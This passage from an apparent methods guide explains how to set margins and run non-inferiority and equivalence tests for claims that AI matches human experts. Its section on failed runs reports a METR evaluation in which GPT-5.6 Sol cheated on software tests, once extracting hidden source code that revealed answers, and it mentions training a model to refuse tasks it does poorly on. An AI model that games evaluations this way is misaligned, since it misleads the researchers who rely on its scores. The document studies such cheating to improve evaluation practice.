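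PRISM, a human-built recipe, scored 0.175. A model that skipped mid-training scored 0.095, and one trained on a naive mixture, with equal shares of all 15 datasets, scored 0.117. Either of these lower scores could serve as the floor. The table shows the margin that preserves half of PRISM's advantage over each.

| Floor | Floor score | Human advantage | Margin (half) | Lowest score inside the margin |
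|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.135 |
| Naive mixture | 0.117 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.146 |

The naive mixture is the better floor if the claim is about expertise, because anyone could produce it without knowing which data to choose. Skipping mid-training is a reasonable floor for testing whether the agent achieved anything. Researchers should choose between them beforehand, since a weaker floor always gives a wider margin. The lowest-scoring agent in the study made the model worse and scored 0.039. Using that score as the floor would give a margin of 0.068 and allow any score above 0.107 to pass, including the naive mixture's.

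An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.155 with one of the two software frameworks that Zhou and colleagues tested. Its shortfall of 0.020 lies inside both margins, but that is not enough to pass, because the confidence limit must also lie inside the margin.

The margins in the table are also too wide by the regulators' standard, because they start from the estimated advantage instead of its lower confidence limit. Zhou and colleagues give one score for each reference and describe no repeat runs, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.080 came from a lucky training run, and there is no confidence limit to use as M1. Their intervals for other comparisons come from resampling the test questions, which accounts for variation from the choice of questions but not from training.

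Even the uncertainty from the questions alone could shrink the margin enough to change the result. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human recipe by 0.143, with an interval of about 0.046 either side. If the human recipe's own advantage over no mid-training were equally uncertain, M1 would be about 0.034 instead of 0.080. A margin of half M1 would then be 0.017, and the DeepSeek agent's shortfall of 0.020 would exceed it. The actual interval for the human recipe's advantage may be somewhat narrower, since low scores tend to vary less, but variation between training runs would widen it.

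AI researchers can avoid relying on old results by running the agent, the human recipe and the floor several times each in the same study. They can then test whether the agent preserves a fraction q of the advantage by checking that the interval for

agent − [q × human + (1 − q) × floor]

lies above zero. With q at one half, the DeepSeek agent's result is 0.155 − 0.135 = 0.020. Its standard error is √(a² + h²/4 + f²/4), where a, h and f are the standard errors of the three average scores. If the scores of all three had a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, five runs of each would give a standard error of 0.011. The result would then be less than two standard errors above zero, which is not enough to pass.

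The model without mid-training, which serves as the floor, averaged 0.095 over the three tests, almost entirely because it scored 0.283 in science. That was the highest science score of any run, but the test is multiple choice, and guessing would score 0.25. The model got almost nothing right in mathematics and programming. On those two tests alone, the human recipe's average advantage must be at least 0.12. A margin based on them would use outcomes that can distinguish good work from poor, which the science test could not.

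### Does "half preserved" mean "matches"?

A score of 0.155 keeps three-quarters of the human recipe's advantage over no mid-training and two-thirds of its advantage over the naive mixture. Some readers might accept that as roughly matching. But a margin of 0.040 would also admit an agent whose true score was just above 0.135. Few people would call that a match, because 0.135 is 23% below the human recipe's score and keeps only half of its advantage over no mid-training.

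Requiring half of the effect to be preserved makes more sense when the aim is to show that a drug works, because the preserved half guards against error in the placebo comparison. An AI study that uses the same rule should report that it tested whether the agent "preserves at least half of the human recipe's gain".

A claim that AI matches expert researchers needs an argument about how large a loss is acceptable. The EMA suggests checking which differences investigators in earlier trials in the same field judged important or unimportant, relating the margin to outcomes that patients care about, and consulting experts and patients. It expects the margin to be smaller than the smallest improvement that patients would consider important. AI researchers can similarly ask what size of improvement their field would publish. A shortfall of 0.02 on these tests is not negligible if researchers would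 present a gain of that size as progress.

A margin chosen this way may be too small to test. Preserving 90% of the advantage over no mid-training, for example, would mean a margin of 0.008. The interval extends 0.046 either side of the estimate, so even an agent that scored the same as the human recipe would need about 33 times as many test questions to pass. The EMA says investigators in this situation should acknowledge that they can't show what they wanted to, and not pick a margin because it is achievable.

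### Margins from disagreement among experts

Experts disagree with one another, so it seems fair to let an AI system differ from them by as much as they differ among themselves. Setting the margin this way avoids having to find a floor or put a value on a loss. It is most common where expert opinion is the only standard for a correct answer.

Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, compared nine such tests for software that detects seizures in newborn babies from recordings of brain activity. The best-performing test first measures how well the human experts agree, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It repeatedly resamples the data to see how much kappa varies, and sets the margin at the distance from the average to the 2.5th percentile. The software then replaces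 each expert in turn. It passes if agreement falls on average by less than the margin, judged by the 5th percentile of the resampled changes.

Another of the nine tests bases the margin on differences between individual experts. Each expert serves in turn as the reference, and the others are scored against that person. The margin for the software is the largest difference between two human scores, allowing for sampling error.

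Kljajic and colleagues simulated 116 panels of 30 raters, some accurate and some not, and counted how often each test passed the accurate raters and rejected the others, giving more weight to panels with more accurate raters. The test based on average agreement scored between 0.964 and 0.993. The test based on differences between individuals scored between 0.658 and 0.690, compared with 0.656 for passing everyone. This test takes its margin from the most extreme disagreement on the panel, so a few poor raters can make the margin wide enough to pass almost anyone.

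The choice of test also changed the result for a real detector published in 2019. Replacing experts with it lowered agreement by as much as 0.176 at the 5th percentile, beyond the margin of 0.077. It therefore failed the best test, but it passed a looser one that only required two confidence intervals to overlap. An earlier validation study had reported it as non-inferior under a different criterion.

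Even the best test has a margin that is hard to defend as a tolerable loss. The margin measures how uncertain the experts' agreement is in that sample, so it narrows as the sample grows. With four times as many recordings, it would be about half as wide. The same software could therefore pass in a small study and fail in a large one. The simulations show that the test can separate good raters from bad ones under the conditions tried, but they don't show that a 0.077 fall in agreement would be harmless to babies.

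He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, also replaced human annotators one at a time, but used TOST to check that agreement stayed within a tolerable range. A language model passed the test on a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on a set of political fact-checks (p = 0.155). The second result leaves equivalence unproven, but does not show that the model was distinguishable from people. Unlike the simulated panels, these datasets offer no way to check whether the test results were right.

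Agreement is a poor basis for a margin when the humans hardly agree. Suppose three annotators have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80, and we replace one of them with a program that labels at random in the same proportions as they do. Two of the three pairs now agree only by chance, so overall agreement falls to about 0.27. If the annotators had started at 0.10, agreement would fall to about 0.03. That drop of about 0.07 is within a margin of 0.10, so the random program would pass as a substitute for a human.

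The same problem arises when experts produce scored work instead of labels. If their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two experts differ by 2σ/√π on average, or 1.13σ. With the earlier spread of 0.25 around an average of 1, using this difference as the margin gives 0.28. A spread of 0.40 would give 0.45, so a developer could make parity easier to claim by recruiting less consistent experts.

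A margin of 0.28 would be too wide even with good experts, because 0.28 is the gap between two single attempts and the test compares averages. A system that always scored 0.28 below the expert average would do worse than about 87% of expert attempts. Disagreement between experts is more useful for checking the outcome measure than for setting the margin. If experts' scores vary this much, researchers should find out whether the experts differ in skill or the scoring is unreliable before choosing a margin.

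### Margins from price

A laboratory deciding whether to buy an AI system can ask how much quality it would give up for a lower price. If V is what the laboratory would pay to improve a solution from the floor, scored as 0, to the expert level, scored as 1, the break-even shortfall is

δ = (cost of an expert attempt − cost of an AI attempt) / V.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, an AI attempt cost $8,841 less than an expert's. A laboratory that valued a result at V = $50,000 would break even at a shortfall of 0.18. If the result were worth ten times as much, the break-even shortfall would be 0.018, so a system that is acceptable for routine experiments could be unacceptable for an important one.

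The calculation shows what the loss means to somebody, which expert disagreement and a fraction of the human advantage cannot show. But V is hard to know, and a developer could choose it to suit the result. The margin also depends on what experts charge. If their fees doubled, the tolerable shortfall would slightly more than double, although the system would be no closer to them in quality. The laboratory gains nothing by switching at exactly the break-even point, so a sensible margin would be smaller.

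The EMA does not accept a drug's expected safety or convenience advantage as a reason to widen the margin, partly because the advantage may not materialise. It wants companies to show efficacy against the usual margin and demonstrate the other advantage separately, so that the two can be weighed afterwards. An AI system's price is easier to establish than a drug's safety, but reporting performance and price separately still lets readers with different budgets make their own trade-off. A study that uses a price-based margin can conclude that the system is worth its price to a particular buyer, but it shouldn't report this as "matches experts".

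### Conventional figures

Many researchers will use a familiar number such as 5 percentage points or 20%. Regulators of generic drugs use a convention of this kind. They generally require the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of average absorption, generic to original, to lie between 80% and 125%. An agreed figure prevents arguments and stops each developer from choosing a convenient one. The EMA tells companies to follow any margins given in its guidance for particular diseases.

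A conventional margin loses this advantage when it is applied in a field that hasn't agreed on it. A 20% margin on the mid-training task would be 0.035, which preserves 56% of the human recipe's advantage over no mid-training. On the coding-agent task in the same benchmark, the untrained model scores 0.384 and the human-built system scores 0.539. A 20% margin would preserve only 30% of that advantage, and a 30% margin would let the untrained model pass. Until a field has settled on margins for its own outcomes, a conventional margin is best treated as a starting point and checked against the floor.

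### A ratio or a difference

The margin has to use the same measure as the analysis. A ratio suits quantities that have a natural zero and that people compare in multiples, such as computing time, cost or speed. It also lets researchers combine tasks measured in different units. If lower values are better, as with cost, they should invert the ratio so that a number below 1 still means the AI did worse.

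For test scores, a margin defined as a difference is safer than one defined as a ratio, especially when a weak solution scores well above zero. The DeepSeek agent's score of 0.155 is 89% of the human recipe's 0.175, but the agent achieved only 75% of the human recipe's improvement over no mid-training. The first percentage is higher because it includes points that both would have scored without mid-training. Ratios are also unstable when the human score is close to zero. If experts solve 2% of problems and an AI solves 1%, the ratio is 0.5, although the difference is only one percentage point.

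A ratio margin is equivalent to a difference margin on a logarithmic scale. In an equivalence test, a lower margin of 0.8 therefore pairs with an upper margin of 1/0.8, or 1.25, the point at which the experts are 0.8 times as good as the AI. For the same reason, researchers should average the logarithms of the ratios when combining tasks. If an AI is twice as fast as experts on one task and half as fast on another, the ordinary average of the ratios is 1.25, which looks like an advantage. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1, indicating no overall difference.

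The choice of scale also changes what "half preserved" means. Suppose past results establish that experts score at least four times the floor. Preserving half of this advantage on the logarithmic scale allows the AI to score half as much as the experts, since √(1/4) = 0.5. Preserving half of the ordinary difference requires 62.5% of the expert score, because the point halfway between 1 and 4 is 2.5, and 2.5/4 = 0.625. Researchers who preserve a fraction should therefore state which scale they used.

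### Recognising a bad margin

The most serious fault is choosing the margin after seeing the results. Anyone who knows that the lower confidence limit is −0.18 can find reasons for a margin of 0.20. The EMA strongly discourages setting or changing the margin afterwards, because a company can hardly prove that the data didn't influence its choice. It is similarly sceptical of companies that set out to show superiority, fail, and then reinterpret the trial as a test of non-inferiority. AI researchers do the same when they hope to beat a human baseline, fail, and then call their system comparable.

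Researchers can publish the margin in a registered plan before they run the systems, which gives readers a date to check. If the human scores already exist, as they usually do for a published system, the plan should also state that nobody has yet run the AI on the tasks, because a few trial runs would be enough to guide the choice of margin.

A margin fixed in advance also needs a justification. The paper should say who could accept a loss of that size, and why. "We used 10%" doesn't explain this, and neither does "10% was the smallest margin we had the resources to test". If the paper cites another study for the figure, that study should concern the same outcome, since a 10% loss of speed is very different from a 10% loss of accuracy.

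The easiest way to check a margin is to subtract it from the human score and see what else scores that high. If a trivial solution, an untrained model or the method supplied with the task does, the test can't support a claim about expertise. In the continual-learning problem discussed earlier, even a 2% margin would have included the supplied method. The check takes a minute if the paper reports scores for such baselines, and their absence is a reason for suspicion.

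Equivalence claims often have no stated margin. A 2026 audit of such claims about compressed language models, which are shrunk to make them cheaper to run, found that none of the 16 eligible sources had declared in advance a numerical margin for how much worse the compressed model could be.

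## Running the test

Once researchers have fixed the claim and the margin, the test takes a few lines of arithmetic. Mistakes at this stage usually come from decisions outside the calculation, such as what counts as one observation and how to treat runs that involved a crash, a refusal or cheating.

### From eight differences to a verdict

Take an invented study in which an AI system and a group of experts attempt the same eight tasks, with the expert score on every task set to 1 as before. If either side made several attempts at a task, the researchers first reduce them to one number per side, using the average or whatever summary the claim specifies. Subtracting the human score from the AI score then gives one difference per task:

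−0.30, 0.10, −0.05, 0.25, −0.20, 0.05, 0.15, −0.08

The calculation has five steps:

1. Average the differences. Here the average, d̄, is −0.01.
2. Divide their standard deviation, s, by the square root of the number of tasks, n. This gives the standard error, SE = 0.183/√8 = 0.065.
3. For a margin of size δ, compute one statistic for each half of the equivalence test: t₁ = (d̄ + δ)/SE for "too much worse" and t₂ = (d̄ − δ)/SE for "too much better".
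4. Turn both into p-values with the t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, because s is only an estimate. It has n − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom here. The p-value for "too much worse" is the probability of a value above t₁, and the p-value for "too much better" is the probability of a value below t₂.
5. Compute the confidence interval, d̄ ± t\* × SE. With seven degrees of freedom, t\* is 1.895 for a 90% interval and 2.365 for a 95% interval.

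The 90% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.11 and the 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.14. The ordinary test of no difference gives p = 0.88, whatever the margin. The other tests depend on it:

| Margin | p, too much worse | p, too much better | Non-inferiority (2.5%) | Equivalence (5% each half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.067 | Undecided | Not shown |
| 0.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 | Undecided | Passed |
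| 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.007 | Passed | Passed |

Although the two averages are almost identical, the study can support a parity claim with a margin of 0.20 but not with a margin of 0.10.

The system in the middle row passes the equivalence test but fails the non-inferiority test because the two tests use different levels. An equivalent system should also be non-inferior, and the EMA avoids this contradiction by using the 95% interval for both tests. A study that uses the usual levels should report both intervals so that nobody can pick the more convenient test afterwards.

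### Why the test and the interval give the same verdict

Researchers reject "too much worse" when (d̄ + δ)/SE > t\*. Multiplying by SE and rearranging gives

d̄ − t\* × SE > −δ,

which means that the lower limit of the interval is above −δ. They reject "too much better" when (d̄ − δ)/SE < −t\*, which rearranges to

d̄ + t\* × SE < δ,

so the upper limit is below δ. Both hold exactly when the whole interval lies between the margins. With each half tested at 5%, this is the 90% interval.

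TOST needs no correction for running two tests, although each extra test usually adds a chance of a false positive. It supports a claim of equivalence only if both tests reject. A system can't be both too much worse and too much better than the experts, so at most one of those rejections can be wrong. If each test is run at the 5% level, a false claim of equivalence therefore occurs at most 5% of the time.

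### Unpaired groups

Sometimes the AI and the experts did not attempt the same tasks, or the study compares repeated runs of two systems on a single problem. There are then no pairs to subtract. Welch's version of the t-test uses the difference between the group averages and a standard error built from both spreads:

SE² = s_A²/n_A + s_H²/n_H

where A stands for the AI and H for the humans. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, except for the degrees of freedom:

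(s_A²/n_A + s_H²/n_H)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_H²/n_H)²/(n_H − 1)]

Giving up the pairing makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose that in the invented study each side's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.30, mostly because some tasks are harder for everyone. Pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. Without pairing, the standard error rises from 0.065 to 0.15, which is too large to pass the test even with the margin of 0.20.

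Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two training methods, with two runs each, is an extreme case of Welch's test. One method's scores varied about three times as much as the other's, which left only 1.2 degrees of freedom. The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, nearly four times as wide as the region between the margins.

### Paired pass-or-fail results

When each task is either solved or not, only the tasks on which the AI and the experts disagree carry information about the difference in their success rates. Let b be the number of tasks that only the AI solved, c the number that only the experts solved, and n the total number of tasks. The estimated difference is (b − c)/n. McNemar's test, the usual test of no difference for such data, compares b with c. It can't be used with a margin because it assumes that the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely.

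A score test replaces that assumption with a shortfall of exactly δ. Its statistic is

z = (b − c + nδ) / √[n(2q − δ − δ²)]

where q is the estimated probability that only the experts solve a task if the AI really is δ worse:

q = [u + √(u² − 8ncδ(1 + δ))] / 4n, with u = b + c + (2n − b + c)δ.

The AI passes the non-inferiority test if z is above 1.96.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) reports real counts, though it compares two AI models rather than an AI with human experts. Of 542 programming tasks, a small model solved 48 that a larger but more heavily compressed model missed, and the larger model solved 45 that the small one missed. McNemar's test gives p = 0.84. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the formula gives q = 0.103 and z = 1.97, so the small model narrowly passes the non-inferiority test (p = 0.024).

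Results this close to the threshold can depend on the method. For two other comparisons in the same paper, a score test gave p = 0.051 and a bootstrap gave p = 0.041, after correction for multiple testing. These values fall on opposite sides of the 5% level that Patodiya used for non-inferiority. Patodiya also discloses choosing the margin after seeing the data, and reports that the verdicts would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is a narrow range.

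### Ratios

For ratios, researchers run the same test on the logarithm of each task's ratio and then convert the limits back. For example, if the average logarithm over eight tasks is −0.05 with a standard error of 0.08, the estimated ratio is 0.95 and its 90% interval runs from 0.82 to 1.11, which is inside margins of 0.8 and 1.25.

The method fails if either side scores zero on a task, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding a small constant to every score makes the calculation possible, but the size of the constant can then determine the result.

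### Bootstraps

Some outcomes have no simple formula for the standard error. An example is the share of the experts' advantage over a floor that the AI preserves, which divides one average by another. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeating the study on a computer with the data in hand:

1. Draw as many tasks as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
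2. Within each drawn task, draw the AI's runs and the experts' attempts in the same way.
3. Compute the outcome.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the 90% interval.

The order matters because each run belongs to a particular task, and drawing runs from one common pool would ignore the differences between tasks. Drawing both tasks and runs tends to count the variation between runs twice, since the original task averages already contain it. This usually makes the interval slightly too wide. For a plain average, the t-test on one difference per task is simpler and more accurate.

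### Why 48 runs on eight tasks are not 48 observations

Suppose each of the eight differences in the invented study is the average of six AI runs, and runs on the same task vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.15. A researcher could put all 48 values into one t-test. Their overall standard deviation is 0.22, so the standard error appears to be 0.22/√48 = 0.032, and the 90% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.04. With the same data, the AI now passes at the margin of 0.10 that it failed before.

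The calculation is wrong because the 48 values are not independent. If a task suits the AI, all six runs on it tend to score well. They also share the same human score, so one expert's bad day lifts all six differences. With m runs on each of n tasks, the correct standard error is

SE² = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

where σ_b is the spread of the true differences between tasks and σ_w the spread between runs on one task. Extra runs reduce only the second term. In the example, even a thousand runs per task would lower the standard error only from 0.065 to 0.061. The 48 runs are worth about as much as 12 or 13 independent observations.

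Wrongly treating the 48 runs as independent makes false parity claims more common. If the AI's true shortfall were exactly 0.10, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 should pass it at most 5% of the time, but this analysis would pass it about 20% of the time.

Averaging the runs on each task before testing solves the problem when every task has the same number of runs. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a more general non-inferiority test for measures such as accuracy. The test adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster of related observations and estimates the variance from those totals. Observations within a cluster can depend on one another in any way, as long as the clusters are independent. For two models scored on the same data, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so the test keeps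 the benefit of pairing.

If three of the eight tasks come from the same research paper, or one expert attempted four of them, the study has fewer than eight independent units. Researchers should group the tasks by paper or expert where they can, and otherwise say that the interval is probably too narrow.

Runs are the right unit only for the narrower claim about these eight particular tasks. Knopov and Shvai show that when all runs share a fixed set of test items, the spread between runs determines the error of the comparison on that set. In the example, the standard error for the narrow claim would be 0.15/√48, or 0.022, if the human scores were known exactly. The 0.032 from pooling everything is therefore too small for the broad claim and too large for the narrow one. But human scores are rarely known exactly, and with one expert attempt per task, more AI runs can't show how much the human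 score would have varied.

### What small numbers do to the methods

Many formulas use the normal distribution, which is accurate only for large samples. With eight tasks, using the normal value of 1.645 instead of the t value of 1.895 makes the 90% interval too narrow and raises the error rate of each one-sided test from 5% to 7%. With four tasks, the correct t value is 2.353.

Bootstraps have the same weakness, and they also understate the variance of an average by a fraction 1/n, which is negligible for 500 tasks but one-eighth for eight tasks and half for two. Resampling the eight invented differences gives a 90% interval from about −0.11 to 0.09, compared with −0.13 to 0.11 from the t-test. The method of Hong and colleagues, which also relies on large samples, gives nearly the same interval as the bootstrap. With a margin of 0.12, the AI would pass under either of these methods but fail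 under the t-test. If the differences follow a normal distribution, each one-sided test under these two methods has a false-positive rate of about 8% instead of the intended 5%.

Knopov and Shvai simulated pairs of identical training methods and counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true difference of zero. With two runs per method and large variation between runs, a bootstrap that resampled both runs and test items produced intervals containing zero only 84% of the time, and 73% when the runs' scores on individual items were more closely related. The 84% rose to 94–95% with five to eight runs. A bootstrap that resampled only the test items, as in many AI papers, stayed near 53% regardless of the number of runs because it left out the variation between them.

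The t-test held up much better. Knopov and Shvai drew small groups from 1,000 real training runs, a minority of which scored very poorly, and made the two groups differ by exactly the margin. The test wrongly declared equivalence about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. But both groups came from the same collection of runs, so the skew in their scores largely cancelled out. It would not cancel out in the same way if an AI that occasionally fails completely were compared with experts who rarely do.

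Suppose an agent ties with the experts on four tasks in five and scores zero on the fifth, so its true shortfall is 0.20. A study with eight tasks has a 0.8⁸, or 17%, chance of including none of the failures. All eight differences would then be zero or close to it, and the agent would easily pass a t-test or a bootstrap because the interval would be very narrow. The score test is more conservative but still approximate. With no disagreements on eight tasks and a margin of 0.20, it gives p = 0.08, when the exact probability is 0.17. No calculation can correct for failures missing from the sample, so if a system is known to fail occasionally, the only remedy is to test it on more tasks.

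### Failed runs, refusals and cheating

Drug trials have a similar problem with patients who stop taking their medicine. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis includes only patients who followed the trial's rules.

Intention-to-treat analysis is the cautious choice in a superiority trial. The FDA points out that it is not cautious in a non-inferiority trial, because patients who stop taking either drug make the groups look more alike. Investigators therefore used to run a per-protocol analysis as well, and in 2000 the EMA gave the two equal importance. Mendolia recounts how opinion has since changed, and the EMA now advises against using per-protocol analysis by default. Patients who stay on a drug are often those who do well on it, so the analysis compares two self-selected groups. Slides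 by Lynggaard (2024) also cite international guidance that per-protocol analysis may not correspond to any estimand worth estimating.

In an AI study, including every AI run is normally the cautious choice, because crashes and refusals lower the AI's score. But including every human attempt makes parity easier to claim, because attempts by experts who gave up after an hour lower the human score. Under the EMA's principle, which covers both cases, the estimate should neither overstate the benefit of the new treatment nor understate that of the comparator.

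The invented study shows how much can depend on one task. Suppose the AI had refused the first task, on which it would have scored 0.30 below the experts.

| Treatment of the refused task | Average difference | 95% interval | Non-inferiority, margin 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | +0.03 | −0.11 to 0.17 | Passed |
| Enter the expert score minus the margin | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.14 | Passed |
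| Score it as zero | −0.10 | −0.42 to 0.23 | Undecided |

Leaving the task out gives the AI a better result than attempting it would have. A developer could exploit this by training a model to refuse whatever it is bad at. The second row follows an FDA suggestion to fill in missing data as if the new drug were inferior. This suits a result that is missing for reasons unrelated to quality, though it treats the filled-in value as if it had been observed. Scoring the task as zero is right for a claim that covers every task of this kind.

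Cheating can have an even larger effect. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

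| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the cheating runs is the equivalent of a per-protocol analysis. It left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. There were few of these to begin with, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. The resulting estimate is much less precise than the one that counts cheating runs as failures, but its lower limit is higher. A developer's claim of a time horizon of at least 10 hours would have passed with the cheating runs discarded and stayed undecided with them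 counted as failures.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is still the best default for a parity claim, because a laboratory can't use a solution that works only by exploiting the scoring. This rule may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. The rule also works only if the cheating is caught, and an automatic scoring script with no check for it would have produced the figure of over 270 hours. According to METR, the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a parity study has to report what the AI was told about forbidden methods.

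If researchers find a loophole, the best response is to close it and rerun the affected tasks for every system. If they repeated only the runs in which the AI used the loophole, until it succeeded without cheating, the AI would get extra attempts.

A sensible plan settles the common cases before the first run:

| Event | Main analysis | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own servers fail before or during a run | Repeat the run, without looking at its score | Report how many on each side |
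| The AI crashes its own program or runs out of time | Score what it submitted, or zero | None needed |
| The AI refuses | Zero, if the claim covers any task of this kind | Leave the task out |
| The AI cheats | Zero | Discard the run |
| An expert gives up early | Replace the expert under a rule fixed beforehand | Keep the attempt as it stands |

The check shows whether the verdict depends on the rule. If it does, the paper should report this next to the claim. Someone who doesn't know the scores should classify the events, using the same standard for the AI and the experts. Experts can also find solutions online or submit work that exploits the scoring script.

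### Testing for superiority afterwards

A system that passes a non-inferiority test may also be better than the experts. The FDA allows a trial with one main outcome and one dose to go on to a superiority test without correction for multiple testing. Both tests use the same 95% confidence interval. The system is non-inferior if the interval's lower limit is above −δ, and superior if that limit is also above zero.

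The risk of a false claim stays at most 2.5%. If the AI is worse than the experts by the margin or more, claims of non-inferiority and superiority are both false, but the lower limit will be above −δ at most 2.5% of the time. If the AI is equal to the experts or worse by less than the margin, only a superiority claim would be false, and the lower limit will be above zero, as that claim requires, at most 2.5% of the time.

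The EMA's draft is stricter. It describes the superiority test as reducing the margin to zero, and accepts this only if the trial's plan included it as part of a procedure that controls the error across all outcomes. For an AI study with a single outcome, the two positions lead to the same result as long as the plan includes both tests.

This permission doesn't cover testing several outcomes or several systems. If a developer tests ten models that each fall short by exactly the margin, the chance that at least one passes is up to 22% when the results are independent. Reporting only a model that passed would hide this. Holm's correction, which Patodiya used, keeps the overall error rate at the chosen level. It compares the smallest p-value with the strictest threshold, then relaxes the threshold step by step for the others.

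Moving from a failed superiority test to a claim of non-inferiority is credible only if the study already had a non-inferiority margin and had shown assay sensitivity.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what researchers believe about the true difference before the study, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. Researchers then report the posterior probability that the true difference lies between the margins, a range called the region of practical equivalence. They might declare parity if this probability exceeds 95%.

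With a flat prior, which favours no value over another, the invented study's posterior probability is 1 minus the sum of the two p-values in the first table. It is 83% for a margin of 0.10 and 98% for a margin of 0.20.

These figures give the probability that the AI matches the experts, which is what most readers want to know. "There is an 83% probability that the AI is within 0.10 of the experts" is more informative than "undecided", and a laboratory can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong. A Bayesian model can also include earlier evidence and separate levels for tasks, runs and experts.

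The main objection is that the prior can determine the result when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer believes the difference is probably small and chooses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability that the difference is within the 0.10 margin rises from 83% to about 99%, and the system passes. But the prior alone already gave a probability of 95%. Researchers who use an informative prior should therefore report the probability it gives without the data, and repeat the analysis with a prior that a sceptic would accept.

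A 95% posterior probability also doesn't cap the rate of false parity claims, and capping that rate was the reason for reversing the hypotheses. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) compared Bayesian and frequentist methods on a related problem: choosing how confident a model must be before software acts on its answer alone, while promising a given accuracy for those answers. A threshold based only on the estimated accuracy failed to deliver the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. A frequentist method with a guaranteed error rate delivered it in all of them. A Bayesian lower bound let the software decide more cases on average than the frequentist method in 128 evaluations and fewer in none, but it lacked the guarantee.

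For pass-or-fail data, frequentist and Bayesian bounds are closely related, since the standard frequentist bound is a Bayesian bound with an unusual prior. If an AI solves eight tasks out of eight, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is 69% by the frequentist method and 72% by the Bayesian method with a flat prior. The gap is small, but a developer who chooses the method after seeing the results can pick the higher figure.

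A public claim that AI matches experts should rest on the non-inferiority or equivalence test, because there needs to be a known limit on how often such claims are wrong. The posterior probability is a useful addition, particularly for a laboratory making its own decision. Researchers who want to rely on the Bayesian rule alone can simulate studies of an AI that falls short by exactly the margin, count how often the AI passes, and raise the 95% threshold until that rate is acceptable.

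## How many tasks, runs and experts are needed

An AI system that equals the experts can still fail a non-inferiority test if the study is too small. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should choose the study's power (the chance of passing if the AI is good enough, usually set at 80%) and work out how many tasks that requires.

### Deriving the sample size

Let σ be the standard deviation of the differences between AI and experts from task to task, so that the standard error with n tasks is σ/√n. The AI passes if the average difference lies more than 1.96 standard errors above −δ. This uses a normal approximation, which treats σ as known. If the true difference is Δ, the chance of passing is

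power = Φ((δ + Δ)/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since Φ(0.84) is 0.80, the distance δ + Δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Substituting σ/√n for SE and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 σ² / (δ + Δ)²

At true parity Δ is zero, and the formula becomes n = 7.85 (σ/δ)². For 90% power the constant is 10.5.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks, because the standard error has to halve too.

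An equivalence test can fail on either side. At true parity the two risks are equal, so for 80% power each half may fail only 10% of the time. Each half uses the 5% level, and the requirement is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² (σ/δ)² = 8.56 (σ/δ)²

This is only 9% more than for non-inferiority. With the EMA's stricter 95% interval, the constant rises to 10.5.

If the two sides attempt different tasks, both contribute their own variance, and showing non-inferiority when they are truly equal takes 15.7 (σ/δ)² attempts per side, where σ is now the standard deviation of scores within each group. *Superiority and non-inferiority* gives the same formula for a superiority trial planned to detect a true difference of δ. Smaller margins require more attempts. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 0.35 standard deviations among trials with continuous outcomes, which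 takes about 128 patients per group, and few AI studies have close to that many expert attempts.

### Sixteen tasks or 155

Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as compute-efficient as their experts, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 1.78 on eight tasks. On a natural log scale, the interval runs from −0.80 to 0.58. Dividing its width by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.35, and multiplying that by √8 gives a standard deviation between tasks of about 1.0. This is a large spread, since the ratio on a typical task is nearly three times higher or lower than average.

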